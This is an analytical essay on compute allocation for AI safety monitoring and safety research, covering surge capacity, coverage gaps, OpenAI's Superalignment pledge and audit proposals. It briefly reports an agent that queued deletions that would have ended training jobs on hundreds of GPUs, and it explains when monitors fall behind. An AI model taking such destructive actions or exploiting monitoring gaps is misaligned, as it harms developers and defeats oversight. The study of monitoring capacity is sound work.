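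So a 30-minute target gives the developer some protection against surges that a synchronous monitor lacks. If a surge lasts half an hour, the longest wait is 12 minutes, which leaves 18 minutes for the investigation. The developer can extend this protection by investigating the most alarming cases first. The delay then falls on mild cases, which are less likely to need a quick response.

### What lending recovers

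The 50 idle accelerators could do 1,200 accelerator-hours of other work a day. Lending them out recovers most of the reserve's cost, provided the borrowers can stop their work when the monitors need the accelerators. A server may have to reload a model first, which can take tens of seconds, but that delay is small compared with a half-hour target.

Borrowing jobs that can't be interrupted do less harm to an asynchronous monitor than to a synchronous one. Suppose all 50 accelerators are on loan to jobs that each run for an hour and must finish. When the number of flags doubles, the accelerators come back one by one over the next hour. After 60 minutes of the surge, a new case waits half an hour. If all the accelerators had been available at once, the wait would have taken 75 minutes to get that long. A synchronous monitor would have too few accelerators within the first minute.

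Evaluations are a natural use for spare capacity in the reserve, but those that use tools need monitoring themselves. If monitoring adds the usual 20 per cent, evaluations running on all 50 of the reserve's accelerators would need ten more for their monitors, and none would be left. The developer can instead lend about 42 and keep 8 for monitoring the evaluations. Tests of dangerous abilities might also set off more flags than ordinary work, so the developer may have to lend fewer.

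In the longer term, teams may come to rely on the accelerators they borrow. A research group that has had 42 extra accelerators every day for six months will have planned its next project around them, and it will object when the monitors' average load grows and fewer accelerators are left to lend.

### Slowing the work that needs monitoring

For internal research, a developer can also get through a surge by slowing down the runs that cause the flags. When the flags double, each 1,000 accelerators of monitored work need 350 for monitoring. A developer with 1,250 in total would then use 926 for the work and 324 for the monitors, taking 74 accelerators, or 7.4 per cent, from the monitored runs until the surge was over. If surges take up one day in twenty, this reduces the monitored work over the year by less than 0.4 per cent. A permanent reserve of 350 would leave 150 accelerators idle on an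 average day, or 11 per cent of 1,350.

This only works if the monitors' models can start quickly on the accelerators freed from the runs. Somebody also has to slow the runs, and a team close to finishing an important run will argue for waiting another hour. A written rule with a fixed threshold would be harder to argue with than a judgement made during the surge.

OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in August, though the bottleneck seems to have been engineering rather than a lack of chips. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring to more runs. Many other workloads then had to wait to move into the new environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Since OpenAI was willing to pause this training for two weeks, it could presumably also slow training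 for an afternoon.

Customers notice delays and can switch to another provider. The case for reserving compute is therefore stronger for a monitor of customers' agents than for a monitor of training runs, even if both use the same amount of compute on average.

### Who pays

According to The Next Web, OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost of the new monitoring reflects internal research and that it won't pass the cost on to customers. The monitoring still costs the company money, and OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

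Anthropic used to charge Claude Code users for the classifier in auto mode, which adds a small number of tokens to each action it checks. On 7 August 2026 it stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, a week before auto mode became the default for most of them. It planned to do the same for business customers and people who use its models through cloud companies. Anthropic does not give the overhead as a percentage.

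A user who pays for each check has a reason to turn the checks off. If the developer pays instead, users lose that reason, but the developer has a reason to make the checks cheaper, either by improving the classifier or by buying less capacity for it. Users can hardly tell which the developer has done until a busy hour, when demand for checks is high. But the developer also benefits directly from the checks. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop a large number of programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

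### Coverage in a bad hour

No AI developer appears to publish how many accelerators it reserves for monitoring, how long the backlog gets, or how much traffic its monitors still cover when overloaded. Developers do publish average coverage. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored over 99.9 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026).

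Monitoring coverage also depends on how much traffic is eligible for monitoring. METR later examined OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July 2026, shortly before the August changes. It estimated that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. For agents that staff ran through the company's programming interface, the estimate was only 75 to 94 per cent, with substantial uncertainty (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). Eligible traffic has not necessarily been reviewed, because a session can qualify for a check and then wait in a queue.

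monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test what they claim about their monitors. The first claim on their list is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. An evaluator could test this on an ordinary day and find nothing wrong, even if the monitors fall behind whenever flags cluster. A monthly average can hide the same problem. In a month of steady traffic, 99.9 per cent coverage would still allow 43 minutes in which the monitors check nothing at all.

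## Promises to set aside compute for safety work

A scheduler that guarantees a share of capacity grants it automatically until somebody changes the settings. When a company promises compute to a safety team, however, its managers have to honour the promise again each time another team wants the chips. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The compute was meant for research rather than for running monitors, so the case is evidence of how managers treat such promises, not of how much capacity monitors get.

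### Twenty per cent of the compute secured to date

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. The first paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the company promised the same share "over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. A reader of the first passage would assume that the compute was for the new team, but under the second, other teams could use some of it.

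The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the system's work. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether its methods would detect them. OpenAI left the safety of current products such as ChatGPT to existing teams.

Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI thus benefited from it immediately, before it had to withhold any chips from other teams.

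### Refused requests

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent.

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings. The Superalignment team's budget was far below the promised share, and the company's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

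Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, citing four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher said most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

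The age of the chips matters a good deal. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 20 per cent of a company's chips has only about 8 per cent of the company's computing power when all the team's chips are old and all the others are new.

After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. He also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities (Fortune, 2024). Five of Kahn's sources backed his account and said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never came back to work after that month, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its allocation,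 whereas an allocation set in a scheduler would have stayed in place without him.

Most of this account comes from anonymous people who may have had grievances, although some also feared losing valuable equity by speaking. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's posts by thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the compute.

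### Three readings of one promise

One source told Kahn that the company had never set a clear metric for the 20 per cent, so the team did not know whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little until the last year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Accelerator-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
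| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 | 200 |

*Accelerators for safety research under three readings of the July 2023 pledge.*

Under the most generous reading, the company would set aside four times as much compute as under the other two. Under the last reading, nobody could show that the company had broken its promise until the four years end in July 2027.

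The base is also fixed at the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grows. If the fleet in the example doubles every year, it has 8,000 accelerators in the fourth year, and 200 of them are 2.5 per cent. The postponed 170 would be 2.1 per cent. A company that grows this fast could ignore such a promise for three years and then fulfil it with a small share of its compute, long after the research was supposed to have informed its models. "Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that a company has ordered but not yet installed.

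These ambiguities make it hard to say how badly OpenAI fell short. The 1 to 2 per cent that Farrow and Marantz report is a share of the company's compute at the time, not of the July 2023 base. If the fleet had doubled by then, that share would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the base, which is far below 20 per cent but not far below 5 per cent. The refusals are stronger evidence than the percentages, because OpenAI could have given the team a date if it were only postponing the spending, and according to Kahn's sources it never did.

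OpenAI also named nobody to measure the spending, published no accounts of it and set no consequence for missing the target.

### From superintelligence to safety in general

In July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman to ask what steps OpenAI was taking to honour the promise or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute it dedicated to safety research. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz published the letter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the promise to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He gave no figure in the reply for how much compute safety work had received so far.

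Altman repeated the point in a post quoted by NDTV, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the entire company. This version drops the reference to compute secured by July 2023, so it could be read as a larger promise, but it also covers much more work. The announcement partly supported Kwon, since many teams were expected to contribute, but their contributions were to be to the alignment of superintelligence. It listed the safety of ChatGPT as additional work.

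Under the broader label, filtering customers' chats and monitoring could both count towards the same 20 per cent as research on future systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. A company that has to run filters and monitors anyway could therefore meet much of such a target without giving its researchers more chips. A large research project could also use up a share meant for all safety work, leaving none for monitors.

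### Later commitments

The European Union has since asked developers for something closer to a duty. It published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

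Measure 8.2 of that chapter requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The resources must be appropriate to those risks, and the measure lists computational resources alongside staff, money and access to information. Monitors come under this general rule. An appendix is more specific about evaluations, requiring compute budgets that allow sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Outside evaluators must also get adequate resources. A similar rule for incidents could have helped METR, which had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for more capacity during its investigation.

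The Code does not set a percentage, and "appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion. But an inspector could check whether an evaluation team had to cancel repeat runs for lack of accelerators. Signatories must also track the key decisions in their risk management and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request, though the public gets only summaries. Refusing compute for an evaluation would arguably count as a key decision.

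The Code also describes a sufficient division of responsibilities, which in a large company includes at least one senior executive who supports and monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, the executives who reportedly turned down the Superalignment team were in charge of research and technology, so they also oversaw the work that competed with it.

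In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to outside AI safety researchers in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). None of this capacity would run a developer's own monitors. The pledge averages about $50 million a year, enough for 125 analyses the size of METR's. A sum of money over a fixed period is harder to reinterpret than a share of computing capacity, but the amount of computing it buys depends on the price. At $2 an hour each, about 2,850 accelerators could run all year on $50 million, or half as many at $4.

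Anthropic has published an estimate of the compute it used for safety work instead of promising a share. Safety work took about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That base excludes compute used to serve customers, so if research and development took half of the company's total, safety work would have taken 3 per cent of the total. The figure presumably also excludes monitors that check customers' traffic. One week is a short sample, but repeating the estimate would reveal any decline in the share, which a promise could hide.

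### First into the secured environments

In August 2026 OpenAI gave safety work a different kind of preference, saying it was moving safety and alignment workloads into secured environments first. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Work involving Astra or models built for hacking tasks had to meet the strictest standard, and much of the Astra work was still waiting to resume on 18 August.

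OpenAI gave safety workloads priority during the migration rather than a reserved share of compute. This leaves no chips idle, and it helped safety researchers when they most needed it, because work further back in the queue could not run at all. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the opposite order in 2023, when evaluations waited behind pretraining. However, OpenAI did not publish how many safety workloads moved or how long they waited. The priority also ends with the migration, and it doesn't determine who gets the accelerators once every team can run work again.

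### Arguments over a fixed share

The Superalignment team's experience is a good argument for fixed shares. When managers decide case by case, they compare one safety project with one product launch. Each refusal can look reasonable, but after a year of them the team has 1 or 2 per cent of the compute. With a fixed share, a manager who wants the team's chips has to break a rule that other people know about. A team that knows its share can also plan experiments that take months, which it can't do if it has to keep applying for capacity.

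A company may fix the share before it knows how useful safety research will be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examined this problem with an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, committing early did little harm unless safety work also advanced capability. In the main version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. When the chance at full speed was assumed to be 25 per cent, it fell to 14. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the numbers. That comparison counts against a promise that leaves most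 of the safety compute until the last year.

Some proposals raise the share of compute as models become more capable. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests 25 per cent once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which GPT-6 Astra has 169. Using a public score would at least make clear when the obligation starts. The 25 per cent figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost spent on safety, which is a poor guide to how many accelerators a monitor needs.

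A fixed share of the whole fleet suits monitors poorly, mainly because their load depends on how much work they check. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 accelerators, monitoring needed 200 of them if 1,000 ran monitored models and 800 if 4,000 did. A fixed 5 per cent is 500 accelerators, which would be 300 too many in the first case and 300 too few in the second. A ratio works better, such as 25 accelerators for every 100 that run monitored models, though it has to change when flags become more common or the monitor reasons for longer.

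A target set as a share of spending can also encourage waste. A team that must use 20 per cent can repeat experiments it doesn't need, and a company below its target can relabel other work as safety work. Plenty of research, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes models both safer and more useful, and a manager under pressure will count it as safety.

### Meters, refusals and consequences

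*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to measure where a company's compute goes. The method is meant to verify that companies have moved compute away from making models more capable, but much of it would also work for checking a promise to set aside compute for monitors. The company logs every workload with its accelerator-hours, owner, chip type and time. A monitor's entry also lists the workloads it checks, so an auditor could look for workloads that have no monitor. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, which would show whether a team had received only old chips.

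Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals and an outside auditor verifies them. The company also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it claims do not advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents the easiest relabelling of capability work as safety work, but it also counts some real safety research as capability work.

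They acknowledge that companies could defeat the basic version, for example by misclassifying work or using compute outside the company. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error could be larger than the monitors' whole share in one of their examples, where misuse classifiers take 4 per cent. An audit accurate enough to verify a general slowdown could therefore miss a large cut in monitoring.

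Metered use also doesn't show how much capacity a developer holds in reserve. If a developer holds 250 accelerators for monitors that keep 200 busy, a log of workloads records 200 and counts the other 50 as idle. The developer could lend those 50 to jobs it can't interrupt, and the monitors' reported use would stay the same until their demand next surged. To show that the reserve is available, the developer would have to publish the capacity it holds for monitors, how quickly it can get lent accelerators back, and how much the monitors use.

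For each quarter, a company could publish how many accelerator-hours its safety teams requested, how many it refused and how long the other requests waited. These figures would show shortages that don't appear in totals, and would have shown the Superalignment team's trouble within months. But people stop asking when they are always refused or when an executive tells them to drop the subject, so a fall in refusals means little unless the teams' use of compute rises. For monitors, the equivalent figure is the number of checks that were late or never ran.

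Companies also have to face consequences for reporting false figures. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move it into financial reports, where misreporting brings real liability. They expect executives who face that risk to check the numbers more carefully themselves.

Requiring monitoring can protect compute for monitors more directly than a promise can. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning with tools on its more capable models, so a team that wants to start such a run has a reason to find accelerators for the monitors, provided the company really does stop unmonitored runs. By contrast, no launch seems to have depended on the Superalignment team's results, and OpenAI's leaders could refuse its requests without delaying anything else.
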